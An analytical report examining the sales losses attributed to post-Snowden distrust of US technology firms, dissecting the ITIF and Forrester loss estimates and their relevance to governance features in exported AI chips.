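# What distrust after the Snowden disclosures cost US technology firms, and what it implies for governance features in exported chips

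## What did the Snowden disclosures reveal, and how could they cost American firms sales?

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing classified documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had passed to journalists. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. Many of the documents described how it got data from American technology companies, and some described how it got into their products. Executives and analysts soon warned that foreign customers would buy elsewhere, and published estimates of the damage ran from $22 billion to $180 billion. Some American lawmakers and researchers now want exported AI chips to carry governance features, meaning functions that let someone check or limit a chip's location or use after it is sold. A common objection is that foreign buyers would react as they did after Snowden.

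### The disclosures, June 2013 to May 2014

The first story from the documents concerned phone records and had little effect on the technology industry. NPR's *A Year After Snowden, US Tech Losing Trust Overseas* (2014) dates the industry's trouble to the next day, when the Washington Post and the Guardian reported on PRISM, the US programme for obtaining foreigners' communications from American internet companies. The Post, citing slides that promoted the programme, reported that the NSA collected data "directly from the servers" of Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook, PalTalk, AOL, Skype, YouTube and Apple (Elmer-DeWitt, *Apple denies feeding customer secrets to a U.S. spy agency*, 2013). The Guardian reported that the material included search histories, file transfers, live chats and the content of emails (carried by Common Dreams, *NSA Taps in to Systems of Google, Facebook, Apple and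 others*, 2013).

The companies denied the reports within a day. Apple said it had never heard of PRISM. Google's chief executive and chief legal officer wrote in *What the ...?* (Page and Drummond, 2013) that the government had neither "direct access" nor a "back door" to Google's data centres, and that Google gave user data to governments only in accordance with the law. ABA Journal's *US also collects Internet data* noted that the claim about servers was soon disputed.

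The official account came a year later in the *PCLOB Section 702 Report*, published by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify the categories of foreign intelligence they want. A special court must approve the certifications and the procedures for choosing targets, but it does not learn who the targets are. The government does not have to show probable cause against any of them. The government then orders a provider to assist and sends it a "selector", such as an email address. The provider must hand over the communications sent to or from that address.

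The companies seem to have been right on the narrow point that PRISM worked through legal orders to providers and did not let NSA analysts search Google's servers directly. This was little reassurance to a customer in Frankfurt or São Paulo, because the law permits the government to target only non-Americans outside the United States. Access Now's *PCLOB report fails to consider the rights of non-U.S. persons* complained that foreigners were "precisely the users most frequently and egregiously affected". The claim of direct access also persisted, and NPR was still reporting in June 2014, shortly before the board published its report, that the government had tapped directly into the companies' central servers.

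On 5 September 2013 the Guardian, the New York Times and ProPublica jointly reported that the NSA had circumvented or cracked much of the encryption that protects banking, medical records and ordinary email. Ball, Borger and colleagues, in *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption*, described code-breaking computers and the theft of messages before encryption, but the findings about commercial products mattered most to buyers. The Sigint Enabling Project ("sigint" is signals intelligence) sought to influence product designs to make them "exploitable", and an intelligence budget document put spending on it at more than $250 million a year. By 2013 the project had found ways into some of the chips that encrypt data for businesses and governments, either by working with chipmakers to insert backdoors (concealed ways into a device that its owner does not control) or by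 exploiting existing flaws. The Intercept's *A Redaction Re-Visited* (2016) reported that the NSA had targeted the two leading encryption chips.

The same investigation covered an encryption standard that the US standards body adopted in 2006. Two Microsoft cryptographers found a fatal weakness in it in 2007, and NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. The Times also reported that an American manufacturer had agreed to put a backdoor into equipment ordered by a foreign intelligence target, though that claim rests on one unnamed person familiar with the request. The documents do not name the companies that took part, so foreign buyers could not tell which ones had cooperated.

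After a related report that Microsoft had helped the NSA reach Outlook email and Skype calls before encryption, the company said it had only complied with "lawful demands". The office of the Director of National Intelligence replied that it "should hardly be surprising" that the agencies try to counter their adversaries' encryption, and that the stories gave those adversaries a road map. Before publication, officials had asked the Times and ProPublica to hold the article because foreign targets might switch to other products. The officials were concerned about losing intelligence, but foreign customers who switched would also cost American firms sales.

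The commercial argument predates Snowden. In the 1990s the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose key the NSA would always have held. Opponents, including Silicon Valley executives and senators from both parties, argued that it would destroy America's global edge in technology, and by 1996 the White House had backed down. Buyers would have known about the NSA's access because Clipper was a public proposal, but they had no way to know about the covert programme that Ball and colleagues described.

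In late December 2013 the German news magazine Der Spiegel reported on an internal NSA document of about 50 pages that read like a mail-order catalogue. According to *Shopping for Spy Gear* (Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker, 2014), it offered implants, meaning hidden surveillance hardware or software for other people's equipment, at prices from nothing to $250,000. A rigged monitor cable that let agents see a target's screen cost $30. FEEDTROUGH, a program for Juniper Networks' firewalls, could survive reboots and software upgrades. Other tools hid in the software that starts a computer, so wiping the hard drive would not remove them. The NSA could attack products from several vendors, including Cisco, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and the Chinese company Huawei, according to Illinois Public Media's *Report Details NSA’s Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data*.

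Appelbaum and colleagues found nothing in the documents to suggest that the companies had helped the NSA or even known about the tools. Cisco said it did not work with any government to modify its equipment or install backdoors. Juniper, Western Digital and Huawei said they knew of no such modifications, and Dell said only that it respected the laws of the countries where it operated. Many of the entries dated from 2008, and some of the listed servers were no longer sold. A catalogue of tools is weak evidence of how many machines the NSA had compromised, though FEEDTROUGH was used on "many target platforms", according to its entry.

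Some of the catalogue's tools required physical access, and the Associated Press (2013) highlighted Der Spiegel's report that American spies intercepted computer deliveries. That claim got far more attention in May 2014. On 12 May the Guardian ran an extract from a new book by the journalist Glenn Greenwald, and the book's photographs came out afterwards, according to TechRadar's *Photos reveal NSA tampered with Cisco router prior to export*. Greenwald, in *how the NSA tampers with US-made internet routers*, cited a June 2010 report by the head of an NSA department, who wrote that the agency routinely received or intercepted routers and servers being exported from the United States. Agents opened the boxes, installed "beacon implants" that would contact the NSA when the customer switched the device on, resealed the packaging and sent the shipment on. One photograph, reproduced in Engadget's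 *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014), shows a team working on a Cisco router.

Re/code's *Cisco CEO Complains to Obama About NSA Allegations* noted that no one had independently verified the photographs or alleged that Cisco had cooperated. When an interviewer asked Greenwald whether Cisco knew, he said it was unclear. In a reply quoted by IT World Canada, the NSA denied nothing and said that it used its capabilities only for "lawful and appropriate foreign intelligence operations". Cisco's general counsel, Mark Chandler, argued in a company blog post, *Internet Security Necessary for Global Technology Economy*, that a firm which obeys American export law should be able to count on the government not to interfere with lawful deliveries. On 15 May the chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama to ask for new "rules of the road". Facebook's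 founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had already telephoned Obama in March to express his frustration at the damage, according to AFP (2014).

### Four routes from distrust to lost revenue

Buyers can act on a suspicion without confirming it. Chandler warned that customers would look for suppliers they believed, "rightly or wrongly", to be outside the reach of government. In Nextgov's *U.S. Cloud Services Companies Are Paying Dearly for NSA Leaks* (2014), Mary DeRosa, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, similarly attributed the harm largely to "perceived complicity" and said the industry's competitive standing would not have suffered had the NSA's practices stayed secret. It therefore matters little to sellers that PRISM involved legal compulsion and that the Cisco photographs showed interference without the company's knowledge.

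The example below uses an invented American supplier of network equipment and cloud services, with invented foreign customers, to show how suspicion can lead to lost sales.

**The customer cancels or delays.** Suppose an insurer in Munich had planned to move its records to the supplier's cloud in January 2014, for $2 million a year, but puts the project off. If it signs a year later, the supplier loses $2 million. If it never signs, the supplier loses many times more, and in the spring of 2014 nobody can tell which will happen. Real buyers did hesitate. Elly Resende, who ran technology for the 2016 Olympic Games in Rio, told NPR he was wary of the cloud because he could not be sure who else would see data such as athletes' training results. Andrew Bartels of Forrester, a market research firm, told NPR that companies in Germany were shelving their cloud plans.

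**The customer chooses a rival.** A bank in Chile might give a $5 million order for switches to a Finnish manufacturer instead of an American one. The American firm would probably lose the maintenance contract as well, and perhaps the next upgrade, since by then the bank's engineers would know the Finnish equipment. It can lose the sale even if the rival is no safer. Huawei was in the NSA's catalogue alongside Cisco, so a buyer who switched from one to the other would not have avoided the agency's tools. A Huawei router shipped from China would, however, have avoided the interceptions of American exports that Greenwald described.

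**A government bars the product.** If a ministry removes American firewalls from its list of approved equipment, a supplier that would have bid for three contracts of $1 million each, and usually wins one bid in three, has an expected loss of $1 million. A newspaper might well report $3 million. The ban also stops purchases by customers inside the ministry who trusted the supplier all along. Rules that require data to stay within a country can have a similar effect, and New America's *Surveillance Costs* (2014) counted proposals for such rules as a separate cost from lost contracts. In Brazil, President Dilma Rousseff called for an end to the unquestioned use of US-based servers after learning that the NSA had monitored her email. Bartels thought that her stance had spread through the Brazilian government, which owned a large part of the economy.

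**The vendor pays more to reassure buyers.** A hospital group might renew its contract only if an independent laboratory inspects every device, which costs the supplier $300,000. Profit falls by that amount but revenue stays the same, so sales figures do not show this kind of cost. Revenue falls only if the supplier has to cut its prices, or if it passes the cost on and some buyers leave. Schneier's *Entries Tagged "implants"* (2015) describes a similar step by Cisco, which by March 2015 was offering to ship equipment to fake addresses so that the NSA would not know which boxes to intercept.

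The routes can overlap. If an insurer delays a contract through 2014 and then signs with a German provider in 2015, an analyst who adds delayed contracts to switched ones will count one lost customer twice.

### Measuring a sale that did not happen

Company accounts record only actual sales, so estimating a loss means comparing them with the sales the firm would have made without the disclosures. For example, NPR reported on a study by Bitkom, the German technology association, which found that cloud use in Germany grew by 3 percent in 2013, after growing by 9 percent in 2012. Cloud use still rose, but if it would have grown by 9 percent again without the disclosures, they reduced growth by six percentage points. That 9 percent is an assumption, and the figures cover German cloud use as a whole, so they don't show how much American providers lost or whether German ones gained.

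Every way of estimating what an American firm would have sold without the disclosures has a weakness. Using the previous year's sales assumes that the firm would not have grown, and a forecast from before June 2013 includes the forecaster's unrelated errors. Comparing the firm with a foreign competitor can count the same contracts twice, because the competitor may have won the customers the American firm lost. The estimate also has to account for sales that would have been lost for other reasons. If a state-owned bank was going to replace its American servers with domestic ones anyway, the disclosures did not cause that loss.

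A projection of future losses is even less reliable than a measurement of past ones, because it requires estimating both actual sales and what sales would have been without the disclosures. Once the actual sales are known, only the second has to be estimated.

Even once the counterfactual is settled, the estimated loss depends on how it is measured. Suppose the hypothetical supplier's foreign market was worth $1 billion in 2013 and grows by 20 percent a year. The supplier would have kept its 30 percent share without the disclosures, but its share falls to 27 percent after them.

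| Measure | Figure | Likely headline |
|---|---|---|
| Orders, first quarter of 2014 | $71 million, against $75 million a year earlier | Sales are falling |
| Revenue, 2014 | $324 million, up from $300 million | No harm done |
| Market share, 2014 | 27 percent, against an expected 30 percent | A tenth of the business gone |
| "Lost potential revenue", 2014 to 2016 | $131 million | Surveillance costs firm $131 million |

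All of these figures describe the same company. Orders are the purchases customers commit to in a quarter, which become revenue when the firm delivers. They fall first after bad news, and they can recover if customers who paused in the winter sign in the summer. Revenue grows in the example because the market grows faster than the supplier's share shrinks. The share gap of 3 percentage points is worth $36 million in a $1.2 billion market. "Lost potential revenue" adds up the shortfall over several years ($36 million, then $43 million, then $52 million), so it includes money from customers the firm never had. The total grows with every year the analyst includes, even though each year's sales are the same tenth below what they would have been.

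Press reports from 2014 often treated one of these measures as another. The headline of DeRosa's article described cloud companies as already "paying dearly", but the text cited only projections for the following three years. NPR wrote that Cisco was losing ground, but its evidence was one quarter's orders, which were not yet revenue and could have fallen for other reasons. New America's policy analyst Danielle Kehl said that the surveillance programmes "could cost" the industry billions, while in Just Security's summary of her report, American businesses "have reported declining sales abroad" because customers doubted that their data was safe. A company can report a decline in sales, but the reason for it needs separate evidence. Similarly, Chambers wrote to Obama that the allegations, if true, would affect global sales of American networking equipment. Scuiletti (2014), in *Cisco CEO asks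 Obama to curb NSA surveillance*, opened by reporting his claim that surveillance "is undermining" American technology sales.

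## How did ITIF arrive at a loss of $22 to $35 billion?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published the lowest of the estimates on 5 August 2013, two months after the first PRISM stories. In *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?*, Castro (2013) calculated that American cloud providers might lose $21.5 billion to $35.0 billion in foreign sales from 2014 to 2016. Later that month, Forrester's *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* argued that the loss could be as high as $180 billion. ITIF's estimate is much easier to check because Castro printed the whole model in a one-page appendix.

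### The model

Castro estimated losses in the public cloud market, meaning computing services that customers rent over the internet from a shared provider. For each of three years, he took a forecast of spending by customers outside the United States and multiplied it by the share of that market he expected American firms to lose because of the disclosures. He then added up the three years.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | Three years |
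|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-US cloud market | $75.9bn | $84.8bn | $113.9bn | $274.6bn |
| US share without the disclosures | 85% | 80% | 75% | |
| US share after them, low case | 80% | 72.5% | 65% | |
| Loss, low case | $3.8bn | $6.4bn | $11.4bn | $21.5bn |
| US share after them, high case | 80% | 70% | 55% | |
| Loss, high case | $3.8bn | $8.5bn | $22.8bn | $35.0bn |

In the low case, the gaps are 5, 7.5 and 10 percentage points. Five percent of $75.9 billion is $3.8 billion, 7.5 percent of $84.8 billion is $6.4 billion, and 10 percent of $113.9 billion is $11.4 billion. Castro gives the low-case share for 2015 as 73 percent, but he must have rounded it, because only 72.5 percent reproduces his revenue figures. In the high case, the gaps are 5, 10 and 20 points.

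About two thirds of the high estimate, $22.8 billion of $35.0 billion, falls in 2016. The low and high estimates are identical in 2014, and 2016 accounts for $11.4 billion of the $13.5 billion difference between them. The top of ITIF's range therefore depends mostly on a guess about how far American firms would have fallen behind three years later.

Castro also assumed that the American share would drop from 85 to 75 percent even without the disclosures, as foreign providers caught up. His notes give no clear source for either percentage. The size of the estimate depends only on the gap between the shares with and without the disclosures, so a fall from 60 to 50 percent would produce the same loss as a fall from 75 to 65. But the percentages themselves matter a great deal when testing the estimate. If American firms turned out to hold 75 percent of the foreign market in 2016, the year's loss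 under Castro's model would be zero, even though their share had dropped by ten points in two years. If they held 65 percent, a researcher who measured the drop from 85 percent would calculate a loss of $22.8 billion for that year, twice what Castro would attribute to the disclosures.

Even in the high-loss case, American providers' foreign sales stay roughly level, at $60.7 billion in 2014 and $62.6 billion in 2016, while the market grows by half.

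### The survey behind the gaps

Castro based the gaps on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good security practice in cloud computing. Ten percent of the non-US respondents said they had cancelled a project with an American provider, and 56 percent said they would be less likely to use one. He thought it reasonable to conclude from this that American firms stood to lose "somewhere between 10 and 20 percent of the foreign market". The 10 percent matches the share of respondents who had cancelled a project, but nothing in the survey corresponds to the 20 percent, and Castro did not explain why he chose it over 15 or 30.

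The Cloud Security Alliance recruited its respondents with an open invitation. Its *Official CSA Snowden/NSA/Patriot Act Survey* (2013) asked readers to follow a link and answer "a few short questions", and gave the purpose as collecting "a broad spectrum of CSA member opinions". This is a sensible way to find out what interested members think but a poor way to estimate what cloud customers will do, because the people with the strongest feelings about Snowden had the most reason to respond.

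The survey ran from 25 June to 9 July 2013 and had 456 respondents, according to CIO's *U.S. Cloud Firms Face Backlash from NSA Spy Programs*. The Alliance had more than 48,000 individual members, so about one in a hundred took part. SC Media's *Overseas companies reluctant to use U.S. cloud after Snowden NSA leaks* reports that 222 of the respondents lived outside the United States, 138 of them in Europe, and that 207 answered the question about American providers. Ten percent of 207 is about 21 people. Even if the Alliance had picked the 207 at random from all foreign cloud customers, the true figure could easily have been from 6 to 14 percent. Another 31 percent said the disclosures had not affected their plans, a result that Castro left out.

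It is also unclear how many respondents bought cloud services. Castro described the Alliance's members as "industry practitioners, companies, and other cloud computing stakeholders", which includes sellers. Amazon, HP and Microsoft were among the providers that had submitted entries to its security register, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Unveils PRISM Survey Results* (2013). An engineer at a European hosting firm could have answered the survey, even though his employer stood to gain if customers left American providers. ITIF (2013) nevertheless described the survey in its press release as "recent polling of foreign consumers".

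### From a cancelled project to a share of the market

Even if the 207 people did represent foreign customers, 10 percent of them cancelling a project would not mean that American firms lost 10 percent of the market.

If 207 companies each ran four cloud projects of equal size with American providers, and 21 of them cancelled one project each, the providers would lose 21 of 828 projects, or 2.5 percent of their business. They would lose 10 percent only if all 21 companies cancelled all their projects, or if the cancelled projects were unusually large. CIO's report made it easier to treat 10 percent of companies cancelling a project as a 10 percent loss of business, because it changed "cancelled a project" to "canceled contracts", which sounds more like a customer leaving.

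Castro also confused percent with percentage points. Losing a tenth of their customers would reduce American firms' 75 percent share by 7.5 points, but he used 10 points for 2016, which is 13 percent of the sales he expected them to make abroad that year. With 7.5 points, the low-case loss in 2016 would be $8.5 billion instead of $11.4 billion.

On the other hand, some of the 207 probably had no American provider and so had nothing to cancel, in which case the cancellation rate among actual customers was above 10 percent. The survey also closed five weeks after the first PRISM story, before the reports on encryption, the NSA's catalogue of implants and the intercepted Cisco routers. Companies that take a year to change providers would not have shown up in it.

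Castro did assume that the loss would grow slowly, from 5 points in 2014 to at least 10 in 2016. Any such increase would have to come largely from the 56 percent who said they were less likely to use an American provider. Their answer is hard to convert into lost sales because it doesn't show how much less likely they were. If each of them became a fifth less likely to choose an American firm, and they spent as much as everyone else, American firms would lose about 11 percent of their sales. If each became a twentieth less likely, the loss would be about 3 percent. Forrester later asked 1,668 decision-makers outside the United States a more useful question, and 26 percent said they had halted or reduced spending with American firms (The Register's *Snowden didn't scare many out of US clouds says Forrester* (2015)).

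The other evidence available to ITIF came mostly from companies that hoped to win customers from US firms. Castro cited Artmotion, a Swiss hosting company that reported a 45 percent rise in revenue in the month after the disclosures. Mikko Hypponen of F-Secure, a Finnish security firm, told CIO that many customers did not want to buy American, but that many did not want to buy Chinese, Russian or Israeli either. These accounts suggest that some customers moved, but they can't show how many, since a small host can grow by half on an amount of business that would be negligible to a company like Microsoft.

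Another survey to compare with Castro's figures came out in January 2014. PEER 1, a hosting company based in Canada, reported that a quarter of businesses were moving data out of the United States because of the NSA. Claburn (2014), in *Foreign Businesses Flee US Cloud Computing, Survey Finds*, noted that the company had questioned 300 small firms in Britain and Canada, and that the United States was still their most popular place to keep data abroad. PEER 1 could name one client handling such moves, a Canadian host called iDigital with 18,000 customers. Its managing director estimated that it handled 10 to 15 moves to Canada a week, which comes to 3 or 4 percent of its customers a year. He also said that customers had started asking two or three years earlier where the servers were, because of the Patriot Act, the US law that widened the government's surveillance powers after the attacks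 of September 2001.

Castro told Claburn that PEER 1's result was at the high end of what he would expect, that it supported ITIF's estimate, and that the estimate had assumed no more than a 5 percent drop in the first year. This is a fair defence of the 2014 figure, but that figure is only $3.8 billion, and a survey from January 2014 could do little to support the much larger gaps for 2015 and 2016.

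### Nearly half the market was advertising

Castro called his market "enterprise public cloud computing", but his forecasts come from Gartner, a market research firm that defined cloud services much more broadly than most readers would guess. APMdigest's *Gartner Says Worldwide Public Cloud Services Market to Total $131 Billion* reproduces a 2013 release that Castro cites. In it, Gartner expected customers to spend $677 billion on cloud services from 2013 to 2016, including $310 billion, or 46 percent, on "cloud advertising". Services that rent out computing power and storage, which is what many people mean by the cloud, made up only 5.5 percent of the market in 2012.

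The figure that most affects the model's result, $207 billion for the world market in 2016, comes from a forecast Gartner published in July 2012. That forecast, too, included advertising. Two months later, Deccan Herald (2012) reported Gartner's figures and explained that business process services were the largest segment mainly because Gartner counted advertising among them, and that advertising would stay at about 47 percent of the total through 2016.

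Advertising does not fit Castro's argument, which is about foreign customers deciding whether it is too risky to store data with an American company. A shoe shop in Valencia that buys search advertisements from Google isn't trusting Google with its accounts, and it has few other places to advertise if its customers search with Google. The shop might spend less if Spaniards stopped using Google because of PRISM, but the Alliance's survey covered projects with cloud providers and doesn't measure that.

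Excluding advertising, which was 46 percent of the market, reduces the estimated loss by the same percentage if advertising's share of spending was the same outside the United States as worldwide. The range falls from $21.5–35.0 billion to about $11.7–19.0 billion. This is the most important correction to ITIF's figure that does not depend on a judgment about how customers would behave.

ITIF may also have overstated the foreign share of spending. Castro used a 2010 market report to put 53 percent of spending over the three years outside the United States. Gartner's 2013 release gave North America 59 percent of "all new spending" from 2013 to 2016, which leaves 41 percent for the rest of the world. If that split applies to the whole market, the range without advertising falls further, to roughly $9–15 billion. This correction is less certain than the one for advertising, because Gartner may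 have meant only the growth in spending and because North America includes Canada.

The yearly totals also come from forecasts made at different times. The $148.8 billion for 2014 dates from June 2010, when Gartner expected organisations to spend only $112 billion over five years on software, platforms and infrastructure combined. The $160 billion for 2015 looks like a mistake. Castro's notes cite a newspaper story whose headline put the market at more than $180 billion by 2015. SiliconIndia's *Global Public Cloud Services Market To Exceed $180 Bn By 2015* (2013), which has almost the same headline, first says that the market would grow by 62 percent from 2012, to over $160 billion, and then quotes Gartner's figure of $180 billion. The 2012 market was $111 billion, and 62 percent growth takes it to $180 billion, so Castro seems to have used the wrong number.

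The error slightly lowers ITIF's estimate. If the 2015 figure were $180 billion, the low case would rise by $0.8 billion and the high case by $1.1 billion. The error also makes the foreign market's growth look odd, at 12 percent in 2015 and then 34 percent in 2016.

Castro's figure for the overall market was close to later estimates. Gartner's *Worldwide Public Cloud Services Market Is Forecast to Reach $204 Billion* (2016) put the 2015 market at $175 billion, and Gartner (2017) put the 2016 market at $219.6 billion, against Castro's $207 billion. Advertising made up $90.3 billion of the 2016 figure, or 41 percent, a little less than Gartner had predicted. Using these figures and Castro's own split between American and foreign spending, the 2016 loss excluding advertising would be $7.1 billion in the low case and $14.2 billion in the high case, compared with his estimates of $11.4 billion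 and $22.8 billion.

### Changing the gaps

Castro's figures for the foreign market add up to $274.6 billion over three years, so each percentage point of share that American firms lose for the whole period costs them $2.7 billion. The table keeps his market figures and changes only the gaps in market share. The last column excludes advertising, taken as 46 percent of the market.

| Share gap in 2014, 2015 and 2016 (points) | Loss on Castro's market | Loss without advertising |
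|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | $2.7bn | $1.5bn |
| 5, 2.5, 0 (customers come back) | $5.9bn | $3.2bn |
| 2.5, 3.75, 5 (half the low case) | $10.8bn | $5.8bn |
| 5, 5, 5 (the gap stops growing) | $13.7bn | $7.4bn |
| 5, 7.5, 10 (Castro's low case) | $21.5bn | $11.7bn |
| 5, 10, 20 (Castro's high case) | $35.0bn | $19.0bn |
| 5, 15, 30 | $50.7bn | $27.5bn |

Five of the seven rows start with the same 5-point gap in 2014, but their totals run from $5.9 billion to $50.7 billion. In August 2013 nobody had evidence to show which total was right. The Alliance's survey covered what respondents did and felt over a few weeks, so it could not show how long distrust would last or whether customers who left would return in 2015. Both of Castro's cases assume that distrust keeps growing, which was possible. But a reader who sees a range of $22 to $35 billion will probably take $22 billion as a cautious minimum,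 although the survey supports a loss of $6 billion about as well.

### ITIF's case, and its interests

Castro was more cautious about these numbers than most of the people who repeated them. He wrote that "the data are still thin" and that the extent of the damage was unclear, partly because the government had not yet responded, but that one could still make "some reasonable estimates about the potential impact". ITIF's press release called any estimate preliminary. The exercise was worth doing as a way to find out whether the loss would be in the millions or the billions, and almost any plausible gap gives an answer in billions. Officials were weighing surveillance without any figure for its commercial cost, and Castro's main complaint was that "the economic consequences of national security decisions should be part of the debate". The main problem is that figures such as $21.5 billion look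 like measurements. By January 2014, Claburn was reporting only the top of the range, that American providers "would eventually lose 20% of the foreign market".

A large loss estimate would help ITIF's policy aims. Castro wanted the government to declassify more about PRISM, to let companies publish more about the requests they received, and to write transparency rules into trade agreements, including the one it was then negotiating with the European Union. He did not ask for the programme to end. He also argued that customers gained little by moving to a European provider, because most developed countries have treaties that let them obtain data held in one another's territory, and because German law allowed intelligence officials to monitor telecommunications without a court order. If customers came to accept this, some would presumably return to US providers, but neither of his estimates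 allows for that.

The report describes ITIF as a non-profit, non-partisan think tank and does not mention its funders. Bekker (2013), in *Calculating PRISM's Carnage*, called it a lobbying organisation that included executives from Microsoft, Cisco and HP, and warned that such groups' studies "almost always overestimate the costs to industry of government actions". Those companies had an interest in looser secrecy rules, but they were also trying to persuade foreign customers that nothing was wrong, and a report that foreigners were leaving in large numbers can't have helped. The evidence for bias in the model itself is mixed. Including advertising nearly doubles the result, while the mistake over 2015 lowers it, and anyone could correct both because Castro published every input.

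Castro thought the loss could exceed his high case if foreign governments used PRISM as a reason to shut out American firms, and ITIF returned to the subject in 2015. He had some grounds for concern, since German data protection authorities had already called for a halt to transfers under Safe Harbor, the arrangement that let American companies receive Europeans' personal data. But several of his examples predate the disclosures. France had put €135 million into a domestic cloud venture, and the head of Deutsche Telekom's T-Systems had argued in 2011 that German providers could sell protection from American law. In 2012 the European Commission described its cloud strategy as a way of "better competing against the United States in particular". Some of these governments would probably have favoured their own providers even without PRISM.

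## Why did Forrester say $180 billion in 2013 and $47 billion in 2015?

Forrester's two totals cover different companies. James Staten, an analyst at Forrester, thought Castro's range was too low, and in a blog post later in August 2013 he added other losses to its top figure, $35 billion, to reach $180 billion. Foreign firms would have borne most of that. In April 2015 Forrester published a survey-based estimate of $47 billion, nearly all of which fell on American outsourcing firms, a group Staten had left out of his sum. Several reporters compared the totals as if they covered the same companies and concluded that the damage had come to about a quarter of the forecast.

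### The parts of the $180 billion

Staten's post for Forrester adds up four losses over the years to 2016.

| Who loses the sales | Reason | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud providers | Foreign customers leave (ITIF's high case) | $35bn |
| American cloud providers | American customers avoid them for overseas business | $10bn |
| Foreign cloud providers | Customers fear surveillance by other governments | $35bn |
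| Foreign hosting and outsourcing firms | Customers fear surveillance by other governments | $100bn |

The $10 billion estimate is based on the idea that an American company with French clients also has reason to keep their data away from American providers. If the company holds the data itself, the US government has to subpoena the company directly, whereas a provider might hand the data over without the company knowing. Staten guessed that American cloud providers could lose up to 20 percent of this business.

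The other $135 billion has little to do with the NSA. Staten argued that nearly every developed country has a similar agency, and that customers who realised this would distrust providers everywhere. He said foreign cloud providers would also lose up to 20 percent of their business, and that the distrust would spread to hosting and outsourcing, in which a provider houses a customer's servers or runs its systems. Forrester put that market at three times the size of cloud.

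On this breakdown, American firms would lose $45 billion, a quarter of the total. The foreign share is less clear, because Staten wrote that adding hosting and outsourcing to the foreign cloud loss gives "a net $100 billion loss for non-US based service providers". Read literally, the $100 billion includes the second $35 billion, and the total is $145 billion. He probably meant an additional $100 billion, since only that brings the total to $180 billion, and three times $35 billion is $105 billion. In *NSA Snooping Likely to Damage U.S. Cloud Services Industry*, Lemos (2013), who interviewed him, also reported $80 billion for cloud and another $100 billion. The American loss is $45 billion on either reading.

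The foreign part has worse problems. Staten cited ITIF for the claim that non-American providers would supply half of the cloud market, but he seems to have misread it. Castro estimated that about half of cloud spending would come from customers outside the United States, and he expected American firms to win most of it. By Castro's figures, foreign providers would have sold about $57 billion of cloud services outside the United States over the three years. A fifth of that is $11 billion, not $35 billion.

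Staten was also wrong to call the total a "net loss for the service provider space", because it includes American firms' losses but leaves out foreign firms' gains. In ITIF's model, as New America noted, American providers lose their share to European or Asian competitors, so foreign firms gain the $35 billion that American firms lose. The industry as a whole would lose the money only if customers took the work back in-house or stopped doing it.

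He described $180 billion as roughly 25 percent of the IT services market in the final year, which probably compares three years of losses with one year of sales. Castro's figure for the world cloud market in 2016 was $207 billion. If hosting and outsourcing were three times as large, the total would be $828 billion, and $180 billion would be 22 percent of it. The same loss is about 9 percent of sales over all three years. These percentages are approximate because Forrester used its own market estimates.

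### What Staten expected to happen

After adding up the losses, Staten wrote, "Scary picture but probably unrealistic." Companies had been outsourcing more of their computing for years, and few had no data in the cloud. He suggested that any company that thought it was an exception check its staff's expense claims for services like Dropbox. He thought customers valued cloud services more than they feared surveillance, and that leaving would often be too costly or complex. If governments really wanted to watch a company, they were probably already doing so inside its own network. He advised companies to stay with their providers and encrypt their data with keys the providers don't hold.

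He similarly told Lemos that the damage could reach 25 percent if more misconduct by US intelligence agencies came out and European leaders made a political issue of it, but that 3 to 5 percent was a more reasonable estimate. The first condition came true a week later, when newspapers reported the NSA's campaign against commercial encryption.

So Forrester's real forecast in 2013 was that most customers would stay. Few people noticed, understandably, since the post was titled *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*. Forrester's press notice then repeated the $180 billion figure but left out Staten's doubts. It also left out hosting and outsourcing losses, so the losses it listed add up to only $80 billion.

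### How $180 billion became an American loss

Within days, reporters started attributing the whole sum to American companies. VentureBeat introduced it as an estimate for the worldwide industry, then in the next sentence called it a 25 percent hit to "all U.S.-based" providers. A Slashdot summary by the user itwbennett included Staten's doubts but described the $180 billion as a possible loss to the US cloud industry. Even Lemos, who had spoken to Staten, assigned the $100 billion to American managed-service providers, which run other companies' systems.

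Press reports of the figure became even less accurate that autumn. Johnson (2013), in *NSA spying could prove costly to Internet businesses, experts say*, reported $180 billion "a year", although Staten's total covered the whole period to 2016, and made the same mistake with ITIF's $35 billion. Dark Reading wrote that American technology companies might lose $180 billion and compared that sum to a quarter of the annual US defence budget.

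More careful accounts could still mislead readers. A New York Times story of March 2014, reprinted as Business Standard's *Snooping saga*, explained that $180 billion was a worst case for cloud, hosting and outsourcing, but the story was about American firms' losses and never mentioned that the figure included foreign firms' losses. New America's report that July described the foreign providers' part correctly, but in a chapter called "Direct Economic Costs to American Companies". Gizmodo's summary of that report gave the cost to the cloud industry as "$22 to $180 billion".

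That is the range people usually quote. Based on the same two sources, the range for American companies would be $22 billion to $45 billion.

### The 2014 survey

Staten and a colleague, Edward Ferrara, wrote the 2015 report. They used Forrester's 2014 Business Technographics Global Infrastructure Survey of 3,190 people who make business or technology decisions for companies in the United States and eight other countries (Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Brazil, India, Australia and New Zealand), according to *Fears about Prism's long-term impact on cloud declared "overblown"* (2015). Forrester surveyed them by phone and online, in June and July 2014 according to Nextgov's *Foreign Tech Firms Seemingly Unfazed By NSA Surveillance Revelations* (2015). The estimate of lost sales covers only customers outside the United States, where 1,668 of the respondents were based, eight times as many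 as answered the Cloud Security Alliance's question a year earlier.

The survey's choice of countries probably makes the effect look milder than it was worldwide. Four of the eight foreign countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain) belong to the "Five Eyes" alliance, whose agencies share intelligence with the NSA, so a buyer there had less to gain by moving to a domestic provider. The survey also left out China, where American hardware makers reported some of their worst results.

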